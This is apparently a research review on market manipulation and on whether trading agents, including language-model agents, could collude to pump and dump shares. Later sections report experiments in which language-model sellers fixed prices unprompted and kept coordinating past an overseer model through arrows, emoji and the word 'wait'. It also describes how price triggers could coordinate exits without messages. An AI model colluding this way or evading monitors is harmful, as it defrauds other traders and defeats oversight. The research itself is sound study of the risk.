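*Stock Market Manipulation on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange*, by Gerace, Chew and colleagues, examines 40 cases that the territory's regulator successfully prosecuted between 1996 and 2009. The manipulators were able to raise prices and sell their shares, while bid-ask spreads widened and volatility increased. Aggarwal and Wu, whose model of information seekers appears above, also studied US enforcement cases from 1990 to 2001. Prices, volumes and volatility rose during the alleged manipulation, and prices fell afterwards. The stocks tended to be small and thinly traded.

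Such cases show that manipulation can work, but not how often it does. Regulators are more likely to notice a scheme that moved the price a lot, and they may never hear of one that attracted no followers. *Cryptocurrency Pump and Dump Schemes* also says that the US cases may not be representative, and that manipulation is much easier to identify in cryptocurrency markets because the organisers advertise it.

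### Groups that announce the time in advance

Cryptocurrency pump groups are the closest human parallel to agents that agree on a signal. *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme* (Xu and Livshits, 2018) traced 412 pumps that organisers ran through Telegram channels between June 2018 and February 2019.

An organiser first recruits members, typically more than a thousand. A few days before each pump, he announces the exchange and the exact time but keeps the name of the coin secret. At the announced time he posts the name, usually as a picture that is hard for software to read, and everybody rushes to buy. He also tells members to promote the coin to outsiders, hold it for at least several minutes, and sell in small amounts.

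The signal therefore coordinates the buying, but the selling depends on members following the rules, which they generally don't do. Prices usually peak within a few minutes, sometimes within tens of seconds, and members start panic selling at the first fall.

Xu and Livshits follow one pump second by second. At 19:30 on 14 November 2018, at least four channels announced BVB, a nearly dead coin supposedly created by supporters of a German football club. The first purchase came within a second of the first announcement, so a program probably made it. The price more than tripled and peaked after 18 seconds. The slowest channel announced the coin when the price was already at its peak, so members who relied on it had no chance of a profit. Three and a half minutes after the start, the price was lower than before the pump.

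Participation was low. The largest channel had 12,333 members and the announcement drew 1,376 views, but there were only 322 trades in the whole episode. Buyer-initiated trades totaled 1.06 bitcoin and seller-initiated trades totaled 0.58, which suggests that many members were left holding coins they could sell only at a loss.

Many members were victims of the pumps, though they were supposed to profit from outsiders. The organiser knows in advance which coin will be pumped and can buy it cheaply. Xu and Livshits estimate that organisers made about $1.1 million from 348 pumps, a return of 18% and a little over $3,000 per pump. Since they could not tell who made which trade, they assumed that organisers bought at the price just before the announcement and supplied all the coins that others bought as the price rose. If other holders were also selling, the estimate is too high.

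In a group of ten trading agents, the one that proposes which share to buy would be in the organiser's position, and the other nine would be its followers. It could buy the share before it sends the first message.

In about a third of the pumps Xu and Livshits studied, somebody had already pumped the same coin on the same exchange. But many groups did not last. Of 358 channels, 43 no longer existed, and more than half of the rest had been silent for a month. Xu and Livshits suggest that members leave after losing money a few times, and that organisers then abandon the channel and recruit new members elsewhere.

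Outsiders can also exploit a pump. Organisers' early purchases disturb the price, and Xu and Livshits trained a statistical model on such signs to predict which coin would be pumped next. A trading strategy based on its predictions returned 60% in eleven weeks when tested on past data with small sums. In one case, organisers called off a pump after the chosen coin's price moved unexpectedly. Someone may have been acting like the eleventh agent, which buys and sells before the group does.

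### Meme coins and very small markets

Researchers can also search for pumps without reading any messages. In 2018, Kamps and Kleinberg looked for sudden rises in a coin's price and volume, requiring a price rise of only 10%. In *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, Mongardini and Mei (2025) use stricter thresholds for meme coins, which are crypto tokens based on internet jokes or trends and whose value depends almost entirely on popularity. They require a price rise of more than 50% within 24 hours and a fivefold increase in volume, followed by a price fall of more than 30%.

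Mongardini and Mei started with almost 35,000 tokens and identified 707 whose price at least doubled in the three months to January 2025. They followed these for two more months and found 91 pump-and-dumps in 60 of them. The median rise was 144% and the median fall 56%, so a token with both would end up about 8% above where it began. The study's design excludes failed attempts and small pumps, so these figures don't show what an organiser can expect.

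The paper's headline result is that 82.6% of the 707 tokens showed signs of manipulation. That figure includes tokens whose only sign was, for example, a few large holders, which makes manipulation easier but does not prove it. Mongardini and Mei detected wash trading (trading with oneself to fake activity) or artificial price rises in 311 tokens, or 44%.

Some of the price rises cost almost nothing. Many of these tokens trade against a liquidity pool, a shared fund that holds some of the token and some of another currency. A formula sets the price so that the two amounts, multiplied together, stay constant:

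x · y = k

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 tokens (x) and $50 (y), which makes each token worth 5 cents. If a trader buys 500 tokens, 500 remain and the pool must then hold $100, so the trader pays $50 and the price rises to 20 cents. In the cases that Mongardini and Mei confirmed, the median purchase was $54, and half of the price rises exceeded 500%.

The trader in this example still needs followers to profit, because selling the 500 tokens back to the pool returns $50, less fees. The apparent fourfold gain is useful mainly because other people see it on price charts. Of the 60 tokens with a pump-and-dump, 37 had earlier shown wash trading or one of these cheap price rises.

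It is less clear that groups were responsible, because a single trader accounted for two thirds of the cheap price rises and half of the wash trading. In a market this small, one person with several accounts can do what would take a group in a larger market.

| Setting | Typical price rise | How long it lasted | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock pools, 1928–29 (Jiang and colleagues) | About 4% more than the industry | No clear reversal | Later buyers not shown to have lost |
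| Karachi brokers, 1998–2001 (Khwaja and Mian) | About 12% between the average low and high states | Changes visible from week to week | Outside investors |
| The BVB coin, 2018 (Xu and Livshits) | More than threefold | Peak after 18 seconds, all gone in 3.5 minutes | Slower members of the group |
| Meme coins, 2024–25 (Mongardini and Mei) | Median of 144% | Rise took a day at most | Late buyers |

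The table suggests that groups push prices up further and faster in smaller, less closely supervised markets. However, it compares very different kinds of evidence. A scheme in an ordinary small-company share would probably fall between the extremes.

### Bots for hire

Clients can also hire firms to manipulate markets with software. In October 2024, federal prosecutors in Massachusetts announced charges against 18 people and companies over the manipulation of cryptocurrencies. Four of the companies, Gotbit, ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade, described themselves as market makers. Prosecutors alleged that such firms used bots to trade clients' tokens back and forth, making the tokens appear to be in demand so that their promoters could sell at higher prices.

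To gather evidence, the FBI commissioned its own token, NexFundAI, and investigators posed as its promoters. The "AI" was part of the cover story. CLS Global agreed to supply fake trading volume for the token, later pleaded guilty, and was fined about $428,000 and barred from the US cryptocurrency market during three years of probation. Gotbit and its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, also pleaded guilty. A court sentenced Andriunin in June 2025 to eight months in prison, and the firm gave up about $23 million in cryptocurrency.

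These cases show that one supplier can run manipulative software for many clients at once, and that clients will pay for it. Unlike in the ten-agent scheme, each client wanted its own token manipulated and knew what it was buying. The bots also did not have to find partners, agree on a target or decide whether to keep a promise. A vendor could use the same methods to secretly coordinate its customers' trading agents, though the customers would not have asked for this.

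### How far agents trade today

Good figures on trading agents are scarce, partly because people use "bot", "algorithm" and "agent" for different things. Algorithms account for an estimated 70% to 80% of trading in the spot currency market, according to a 2026 CNA commentary, *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*. Most of that trading probably comes from software that follows fixed rules.

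The same commentary gives figures for Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Fourteen of the 20 most profitable accounts are reportedly bots, and AI agents are said to operate more than 30% of the wallets. CNA got these figures second-hand from an analytics firm, and it is hard to see how anyone could reliably tell an agent's wallet from a simple bot's. The 30% figure also doesn't measure the agents' share of trading, because one person can own many wallets.

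The commentary's author, a hydrologist who had never traded, used an AI coding tool to build a trading system in six days. The system reads news and social media, estimates probabilities and places orders on three exchanges around the clock. The author does not report whether it makes money.

Robinhood's launch is the clearest sign of uptake in regulated share markets, but its customer count is the number of people who could use an agent, and far fewer may do so. The professional traders in St. Clair's report of November 2026 still expect a long wait.

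Both impressions could be right. Large institutions have compliance departments and relationships to protect, while an individual can connect an agent to a trading account in an afternoon. Individuals matter more for this scheme because moving a small company's share price takes little money.

The official assessments contain little about that possibility. In April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the financial system had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, though it expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. The summary of the Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) links recent advances in AI mainly to cyber-attacks and operational failures. Ten agents manipulating one small share would not threaten the financial system, so a committee could assess systemic risk correctly and still miss them. CNA adds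 that official monitoring concentrates on regulated firms, and that individuals who build their own agents have no duty to report them.

### No confirmed case

There is no publicly confirmed case in which different clients' trading agents colluded to push up a price. In the known cases of automated manipulation, people set up the software for that purpose.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that agents have not colluded in this way. Agents have been available to ordinary investors for only a few months, and a successful group might look like a few customers who happened to buy the same share. Khwaja and Mian could detect the Karachi ring only because they had every broker's trades over 32 months. To find a group of agents, an investigator would probably need to know which accounts each agent controls, which model it runs on and what messages it has sent, none of which appears in public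 trading data.

Evidence from human traders supports some parts of the scenario. Group buying can raise a price and draw in outsiders, organisers repeat the scheme, and people who buy late lose money, including members of the group. These results depend on how markets and followers behave, so they should hold whether a person or a program places the orders. The evidence that colluders can hold a group together is weaker. The arrangements that lasted relied on a single manager or a closed circle of brokers, while coordination in the open Telegram groups broke down within minutes of each signal.

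None of these cases shows that agents would start such a scheme without being asked. The pump organisers and the market makers' clients had all decided to mislead other traders before any software placed an order. An agent told only to earn a good return would have to discover on its own both the scheme and the need for other agents to take part.

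## Simulated traders that learn from profit

Researchers can use simulations to test whether trading software would discover such a scheme on its own. They build an artificial market, fill it with programs that each pursue only their own profit, and observe how the programs trade after long practice. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology have written two papers using this method. In the first, the programs learn to compete less with one another, which holds prices back. In the second, the programs learn to inflate a price together and then sell, as the ten agents do.

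### A market in which nobody follows the price

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, extend Kyle's model of trading on private information. In each period a new asset appears, trades once and expires, like an option on its last day. Its value v averages $1, with a standard deviation of about $1. (The paper uses abstract units, which the examples below treat as dollars.)

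Two informed speculators know v before they trade, and Q-learning programs play these two roles. Noise traders buy or sell at random, and the standard deviation of their net order, σ, measures the noise in the market. Long-term investors, whom the paper calls information-insensitive, know only the average value v̄. Their net purchase is

z = −ξ(p − v̄),

where p is the price and ξ measures how strongly they respond to it. They buy when the asset looks cheap and sell when it looks expensive.

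A market maker sees the combined order y of the speculators and noise traders, but not who sent which part. It chooses the price that minimises the expected value of

(y + z)² + θ(p − v)².

The first term is the market maker's cost of holding whatever the others do not want, and the second is the cost of a wrong price, weighted by θ. If the long-term investors respond strongly to price, the market maker mostly sets the price at which they will take the other side of the orders. In the main simulations ξ is 500, so the price rises by about $1 for every 500 units that the speculators and noise traders buy.

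A pump-and-dump is impossible in this market, and collusion takes a different form. Long-term investors sell when the price rises, so there are no followers, and no asset lasts long enough for anyone to buy it now and sell it later.

Suppose the asset is worth $2. Both speculators want to buy, but each one's purchases raise the price for both. Each buys (v − v̄)/(3λ) if they compete and (v − v̄)/(4λ) if they form a cartel, where λ is the rise in price per unit bought, here 0.2 cents.

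| Case | Units bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 each | $1.67 | $55.56 each |
| Both keep to the cartel quantity | 125 each | $1.50 | $62.50 each |
| One keeps to it, the other cheats | 125 and 188 | $1.63 | $46.88 and $70.31 |

Speculators in this market collude by trading less on what they know, buying less on good news and selling less on bad. A speculator cheats by buying more, whereas a member of the ten-agent group cheats by selling early. With collusion, the price stops at $1.50, further from the true value of $2 than it would be under competition. This is the opposite of pushing a price up, so the first paper provides evidence about whether software can learn to coordinate, but little evidence about pumping.

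### How the programs learn

Each program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of a state and a trade. The state s consists of the last period's price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. The entry Q(s, x) is the program's estimate of all its future profits, with later ones counting for less, if it trades the quantity x in state s and makes the best choices afterwards. After each trade, the program updates the one entry that it has just used:

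Q(s, x) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, x) + α · [π + ρ · max Q(s′, x′)]

π is the profit the program has just made, and s′ is the state that follows. The last term, max Q(s′, x′), is the highest estimate for any quantity x′ in that state. The discount factor ρ, set at 0.95, is the weight on the future, and α, set at 0.01, is the weight on the newest experience.

Suppose an entry is 1,000, the program earns 60, and the best entry in the next state is also 1,000. The new estimate is 60 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 1,010. The program moves the entry a hundredth of the way towards that, to 1,000.10.

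The program either picks the trade with the highest estimate or explores by picking at random. The chance of a random pick is e^(−βn), where n is the number of times the program has encountered the current asset value and β is 0.0000005. This chance falls to 37% after two million encounters and to less than 1% after ten million.

Dou and colleagues ran each simulation 1,000 times, continuing each run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million consecutive periods. The programs exchanged no messages and did not know whom they were trading against. The last price was the only information each had about what the other had done.

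### What the programs earned

To measure collusion, Dou and colleagues compare the speculators' profit with the two benchmarks:

Δ = (π_C − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Δ is 0 when the simulated profit π_C equals the competitive profit π_N, and 1 when it equals the cartel profit π_M. With little noise (σ = 0.1), each program earned about 54 per period, while the benchmark formulas give a competitive profit of about 49 and a cartel profit of about 55. Δ was about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level.

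The long-term investors lost the 108 that the two programs gained. They would have lost about 98 to competing speculators, because those speculators know more than the investors do. Collusion therefore added roughly 10 to their losses.

Collusion also lowered liquidity and price informativeness. The paper measures price informativeness by how much the speculators' orders vary relative to the noise traders' orders, and liquidity by how little the market maker's holding changes when noise traders trade. The formulas imply effects of the following sizes in the low-noise market, assuming that both programs scale back their orders by the same proportion whatever the news.

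| | Competition | Programs (Δ = 0.75) | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise when the asset is worth $1 more than average | 67 cents | 58 cents | 50 cents |
| Average profit per speculator | 49 | 54 | 55 |
| Price informativeness (competition = 100) | 100 | 77 | 56 |
| Liquidity (competition = 100) | 100 | 70 | 50 |

Collusion harms the market more than the speculators' extra profit suggests. When speculators trade an eighth less than they would under competition, they earn three quarters of the extra profit a cartel would make, and liquidity falls by almost a third.

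### Price triggers when there is little noise

In the low-noise market, the programs arrived at something very close to Green and Porter's price-trigger strategy. They did so in several steps.

At first, both programs trade mostly at random. Aggressive trades, meaning large purchases on good news and large sales on bad, do well against an opponent that picks at random, so the programs' estimates for these trades rise. As random picks become rarer, both programs trade aggressively at the same time. The price then moves strongly with the news, profits fall short of the estimates, and the estimates for aggressive trades slowly decline.

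The estimates for aggressive trades eventually fall below those for cautious trades in states where the last price moved only moderately with the last asset's value. If both programs trade cautiously in such a state, they earn a good profit and the price again moves moderately, so they return to the same kind of state. Each repetition raises the estimates for cautious trades. After a strong price move, however, aggressive trades still have the highest estimates, so both programs trade aggressively. This works as a punishment for whichever program moved the price, although neither has a concept of punishment.

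In the first of three tests of the trained programs, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order to the noise traders' flow. An order worth 0.25% of a speculator's average trade did not change what the programs did next. Orders worth 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all had about the same effect. Both programs traded more aggressively in the next period, slightly more aggressively in the one after, and then cautiously again. A price-trigger strategy should produce this pattern, because it responds to whether the price crosses the threshold, not to how far it crosses.

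One program was then forced to cheat for a single period. It gained and the other lost. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual.

In the last and most convincing test, Dou and colleagues removed the previous price from what the programs could observe, and Δ dropped to zero. Without this indirect evidence of each other's trades, the programs went back to competing, so the high profits had depended on that information.

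This kind of collusion also varied with market conditions, much as cartel theory predicts. It weakened when the programs put less weight on the future and when four or more of them shared the market (the simulations had up to nine).

It also requires a very quiet market. At σ = 0.1, a typical noise order is about a thousandth the size of a speculator's average order. If the paper's noise scale uses natural logarithms, as its range suggests, price triggers dominate only until noise orders reach about 3 units, compared with a little over 100 for a speculator's order at that point. In the earlier example of ten agents, outsiders' orders on the day of the exit varied by 30,000 shares, three times what each agent held. Agents in such a market could not learn much about one another from the price.

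### A bias towards caution when there is a lot of noise

When there was a lot of noise trading, the programs still earned more than competing traders would, but for a different reason. A speculator's profit is (v − p)x, and a random order of u units from the noise traders changes it by λux, so the profit depends more on luck when the speculator's own trade x is larger.

Suppose that aggressive trading really earns 50 per period on average and cautious trading earns 48. A run of bad luck pulls the estimate for aggressive trading down to 46. The program switches to caution, and the estimate stays at 46, because the program updates it only when it trades aggressively again. If a run of good luck had raised the estimate to 54 instead, the program would have kept trading aggressively, and later results would have brought the estimate back to 50. (These figures are invented.)

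The program therefore corrects its overestimates but tends to keep its underestimates. Aggressive trades have the widest swings, so the program is most likely to discard them. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning and describe the result as "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger. Each program could earn more by trading more aggressively, but both gain because they make the same mistake.

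When Dou and colleagues forced one program to cheat in the noisy market, it took profit from the other, which did not react. How much weight the programs put on the future made little difference, as one would expect if no threat of future punishment was keeping them from cheating.

The same bias appeared when the long-term investors responded only weakly to the price (ξ = 5), no matter how little noise there was. The market maker then concentrates on setting an accurate price. Speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so noise traders cause most of the movement in prices.

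The losers differ from one market to another. In all of these simulations there were two speculators, and the market maker roughly broke even.

| Market | Each speculator | Long-term investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| ξ = 500, σ = 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| ξ = 500, σ = 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| ξ = 500, σ = 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| ξ = 5, σ = 2 | +0.54 | negligible | −1.08 |

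Collusion appears to weaken, but not disappear, when noise is between low and high. The working paper describes collusion as following a U-shaped curve as noise rises, staying above the competitive level throughout. In the middle range, some runs ended with price triggers and others with the learning bias, and both worked less well there. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, written for a European Central Bank forum in 2026, is less precise, saying that the programs collude when noise is low or high "but not in the middle".

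Under both mechanisms the programs end up not trading aggressively, as Goldstein told Fortune (2025), and this benefits them in the long run. But only the price trigger is tacit collusion in the sense that cooperation depends on how the others react. Programs with the learning bias are closer to correlated agents. A client that replaced its biased program with a better one would earn more, and the other programs would not punish it.

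### Traders that plan ahead

The second paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, uses a different market and different programs. Dou lists three groups of traders. Positive-feedback investors are the followers that the first market lacked. Constrained arbitrageurs trade against mispricing, but only within limits that keep them from removing it. The third group is a few informed speculators, which are again learning programs and can buy together and later sell together.

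Goldstein calls the programs in the first paper reactive, meaning that they adjust to past outcomes. The programs in the second paper also have a planning module, which lets them predict how a trade will change the situation they face later.

This matters for a pump because the profit comes after the costs. Buying while one's own orders are raising the price looks like a poor trade when judged by its immediate result. A reactive program can still learn the value of buying, since its update rule includes future profits, but that information has to pass back through the table one entry at a time. A program that plans can work out directly that its purchase will raise the price, that the rise will draw in followers, and that it can then sell to them at a higher price.

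According to Goldstein, when good news raised the asset's true value, the planning programs bought so heavily that the price rose further than the value had. They then gradually sold their holdings, and the price fell back to the true value. They made money on both the exaggerated rise and the fall, at the expense of the followers. In his slides for the forum, Goldstein (2026) describes the end of such a bubble as a crash-like reversal caused by coordinated selling. The programs can also drive a price below the asset's value and profit from the recovery.

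An overshoot does not prove coordination, because speculators who act separately also cause one in the model of De Long and colleagues. Goldstein reports, however, that the planning programs traded differently from both the non-collusive benchmark and reactive Q-learning. The difference from the benchmark suggests that the programs did more than anticipate the followers independently.

The programs had to overcome the two obstacles to coordinated bubbles mentioned earlier. The first is weak punishment. If a speculator deviates early, no large bubble forms, and the others can take little away from that speculator. The second is the temptation to abandon the plan once the bubble is large, which Dou calls time inconsistency.

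The programs overcame these obstacles with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. Goldstein says the mechanism resembles the price triggers of the first paper, but that sustaining a whole price path takes more than those. One plausible reading of the term is a series of triggers, in which the price at each stage determines whether the speculators continue to the next. For example, if the price rose less than their joint buying should have raised it, somebody would have held back, and the others would stop buying. If it fell too early, somebody would probably have sold, and the others would sell as well. On this reading, the price itself would serve as the exit signal, and the group would never have to send a message.

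The programs converged on this behaviour when feedback trading was strong. With few followers, speculators who inflate a price have to sell to one another. Arnold and Brunner's formula also helps to explain the result, although it involves no collusion. In the formula, b is the strength of the followers' response and a is the strength of other traders' resistance. If b is a tenth of a, news worth $1 raises the price by $1.11, which leaves almost nothing to exploit. If b is four fifths of a, the same news raises the price by $5.

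This paper comes closest of all the simulation evidence to the ten-agent scheme. Several programs buy together, inflate a price and sell to followers, without exchanging messages or being told to manipulate the price. The schemes begin very differently, because the simulated speculators are well informed and exaggerate a real rise in value, while the ten agents know nothing about the company and have to create the impression of news. Goldstein also reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so it is hard to judge whether such a bubble would still be profitable after ordinary trading costs.

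### How well a simulated market stands in for a real one

Experiments always raise the question of whether people would behave the same way outside the laboratory. Goldstein argues that this is much less of a concern with algorithms, because they do not distinguish between an experiment and a real market, so he considers the results quite credible as a guide to real markets.

Goldstein is right that a Q-learning program will not behave better because a researcher is watching. But whether the findings apply to real markets also depends on how closely the artificial market resembles them, and the first paper's results show how much that matters. The same program colluded through price triggers in one market, through a learning bias in another, and not at all when Dou and colleagues removed one item from the information it could observe. Goldstein's argument also may not extend to language-model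 agents, which read text and could notice signs that they are being tested.

#### Practice in a market that never changes

The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second of a 6.5-hour trading day, 20 million periods would take more than three years and 50 billion about 8,500 years. In discussion slides that share the paper's title, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang (2025) describes the research question as how the algorithms behave once learning has stabilised. Real traders may never reach that point, because rules, competitors and investors would have to stay the same while they learned.

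Dou and colleagues agree that training in a live market is impractical, but say that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them, much as developers train self-driving cars in virtual environments. Simulation deals with the time problem, but the programs that collude in the paper learned together from the start. If two firms train their programs separately, each program may learn a different threshold and a different response to it, and when they meet, one may treat the other's normal trading as cheating. This problem would be smaller if a single vendor had trained the agents together.

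Training a program to pump and dump would also require followers who keep buying after millions of losses. Simulated followers can do that, but real investors might learn, leave the market or run out of money.

#### Few traders and few choices

Most of the first paper's results come from simulations with two speculators. It tests up to nine and finds that collusion weakens as their number grows, which suggests that a group of ten would collude less effectively. A real market would also contain informed traders that never took part in the training.

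For each asset value, the programs could choose from only 15 quantities, ranging from slightly below the cartel quantity to slightly above the competitive one. When the asset was worth $1 more than average, they could buy between about 121 and 171 units, but could not stay out of the market or buy ten times as much.

This narrow range also makes the profit figures less impressive than they look. Under the benchmark formulas, two traders choosing at random from the 15 quantities would each earn about 53 per period, close to the 54 that the trained programs earned. This objection does not undermine the low-noise result, because random traders would not respond to cheating, and because profits fell to the competitive level once the programs could no longer see past prices. It is a stronger objection to the high-noise result. When luck dominates profits, a program may be unable to tell 15 similar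 quantities apart, and its choices could be close to random. The simulated profits of 54 and 54.5 are slightly higher than random choice would produce, which is some evidence of a real bias towards caution, but the difference is small.

#### The dispute over pricing algorithms

Economists have had a similar argument about software that sets prices. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello found that Q-learning programs playing rival sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov argued in 2024 that programs may instead settle on high prices because they have explored too little, and that more thorough exploration makes them compete harder. On this view, the programs have failed to learn that undercutting rivals is profitable, and better software would reduce the problem.

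The learning bias in the noisy market is open to much the same criticism, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that Calvano and his co-authors might not call it collusion. They reply that earlier accounts of high profits without punishment largely depended on restricting what the algorithms could do, whereas the bias they found arises in more sophisticated programs, because reinforcement learning in general tends to repeat whatever has worked. They also report that both kinds of collusion persist over a broad range of learning and exploration rates. Collusion through price triggers became stronger when the programs could observe more of the market's history, so it is hard to explain as a failure of simple software.

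It is unclear how much exploration is enough. The paper estimates that random exploration alone leads a program to try each of the 15 quantities about 1.3 million times. But those tries are spread over 3,100 states, so each of the table's 46,500 entries gets only about 430 random tries on average. That may be far too few in a noisy market, even if it is plenty in a quiet one.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He points out that it means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues state in their abstract that there was no agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. The traders must earn more than they would under competition, and each must be able to gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Economists have long called something similar tacit collusion,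 and the price-trigger result fits that term well. Brown's objection is stronger against the learning bias, where the only thing that discourages a program from cheating is its own wrong estimate of what cheating would earn.

The first paper is still a working paper, which Dou and colleagues were revising for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025. They call the study a proof of concept.

#### Other kinds of software

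Results for Q-learning may not carry over to the agents that ordinary investors now use, many of which run on language models. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared Q-learning agents with language-model agents in a simulated investment fund, where each investor decided whether to withdraw its money. The Q-learning investors all withdrew together, even when the fund's prospects were good. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a learner avoids an action after one bad result and so never discovers that the action has become safe. The over-pruning of aggressive trades looks like the same process.

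Investors run by language models never withdrew when prospects were good. When prospects were middling, they struggled to coordinate and their decisions were harder to predict. On this evidence, a group of language-model traders would be less likely than Q-learning programs to converge on a common strategy through trial and error. But language-model traders can coordinate by talking to one another, which the programs in all these simulations could not do.

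## Experiments with language-model agents that can talk and trade

When language-model traders can message each other, one can propose a plan and the others can accept it in their next reply, with no training beforehand. Most experiments on this have used agents that sell goods rather than shares. The work began with *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which language models set prices for competing sellers. Prices settled well above the competitive level, although nobody had told the agents to collude. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) then studied markets with several goods, where agents can collude by dividing the goods among themselves.

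### Five sellers with a message channel

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) added messaging. Five buyers and five sellers, all run by GPT-4.1, traded an unnamed heavy metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost its seller $80 and was worth $100 to any buyer, so the paper takes $90 as the competitive price. Each agent could trade one lot a round, at a price halfway between the matched bid and offer. The sellers' instructions were to make as much profit as possible for their company, with no mention of working together.

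In ten sessions, each seller could send one message a round to all the other sellers, and in another ten, sellers could not send messages. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, read the sellers' private reasoning and scored it for coordination from 1 to 4. Sellers who could send messages scored higher and asked for more than $90 on average, and their asking prices gradually became more similar. In one example, a seller urged the others to hold firm as early as the first round.

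Agrawal and colleagues also tested two kinds of pressure. In some sessions, sellers received a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission those that did not keep up their profit margins. In others, the instructions warned that colluding sellers would lose their licence, and an overseer model read the messages. If the overseer found clear collusion, all later messages could contain at most five characters.

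| Condition | Average trade price | Total profit of the sellers |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages and both | $96.16 | $450 |

The sellers that could talk earned less than those that could not. Dividing their profit by their margin suggests that they sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots, compared with 79 without messages. They had agreed on prices that buyers often refused to pay. The uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that talking raised profits. A trading group could make the same mistake by agreeing on an exit price that no outsider will pay.

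Pressure from the chief executive raised prices most, even with an overseer present. This is weaker evidence of collusion than it seems, because the chief executive also told sellers that management was tracking the average price of each seller's completed trades. Each seller therefore had a reason to refuse low bids, whatever the others did. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate when messages were limited to five characters, by sending arrows, emoji or the word "wait".

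### An optional chat

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, compared 13 models. In each game, three buyers and three sellers submitted sealed bids and offers over eight rounds. The only goal was to maximise total profit. Agents could message one another privately or stay silent, and the instructions contained no hint about what the messages were for.

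OpenAI's o3 then read the records and gave agents an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. DeepSeek R1 reached 71%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 39%, Claude Opus 4 36% and GPT-4o 23%. Every model tried to fix prices in at least some games.

Some sellers also took turns. A Grok 4 seller proposed, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid." Rotation could help a trading group share its gains fairly. If the ten agents in the earlier example rotated their selling order over ten schemes, each would average $10,000 a scheme, instead of between $5,500 and $14,500. But the group would have to last for ten schemes, and a member due to sell last could still sell early.

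The scores probably overstate how much collusion, in the ordinary sense, took place. In games where sellers could not message each other, some agreed on a price with a buyer instead, and o3, the judge, scored these deals 9 or 10 out of 10. Such a deal may defeat the purpose of a sealed-bid auction, but in other markets it is normal trading. o3 was also one of the models tested, and 51% of its own games scored at least 7. A high score also does not show that prices or profits rose.

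Whether the agents acted unprompted depends partly on how "unprompted" is defined. Nobody suggested collusion to them, but the LessWrong prompt told each agent that it was only an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which may have made it less careful. Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to treat a channel between sellers as an implicit nudge to collude. Real trading agents may have no such channel unless somebody builds one.

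### When high prices break down

The agents in these experiments were mostly well matched, and differences between agents can undo collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, put two sellers that could not message each other in a market for up to 1,000 rounds. Both ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each seller's prompt gave its own cost of $1 and up to 100 past rounds of its own results and its rival's prices, but not how demand worked. The prompt also stated how much weight to put on future profits, either 0.95 for a patient agent or 0 for one that considers only the current round.

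The competitive price in this market is $1.47, and a monopolist would charge $1.92. Two patient agents settled at $1.80, while two that gave no weight to the future settled at $1.47. Keppo and colleagues then changed one of the two patient agents at a time and ran each variation ten times.

| Change to one of the two agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Cares only about the current round | 10% |
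| Cannot see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Is a trained Q-learning program that no longer learns | 2% |
| Is a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| Runs on a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model | 21% |

The Q-learning program disrupted cooperation because it kept changing its price, whatever the language model did to encourage stability. Model size made little difference, as the larger model set a high price early and the smaller one eventually followed it. Clients therefore can't rely on a mixture of strong and weak agents to prevent collusion.

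The paper also reports that collusion weakens as sellers are added, with prices 36% above the competitive level for three sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. These figures understate the gap because they compare every group with the competitive price for two sellers, and that price should be lower for larger groups. The paper's demand formula gives competitive prices of about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five, which makes the actual prices 46%, 23% and 15% too high. The five sellers never settled on a common price, but they still weren't fully competing.

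The experiments follow a simple model in which sellers cooperate until somebody detects cheating, then compete forever. Cooperation holds if each seller's weight on the future, δ, satisfies

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)),

where C is the profit per round from cooperating, D the profit from cheating once, N the competitive profit, and ρ the chance that the other seller detects the cheating.

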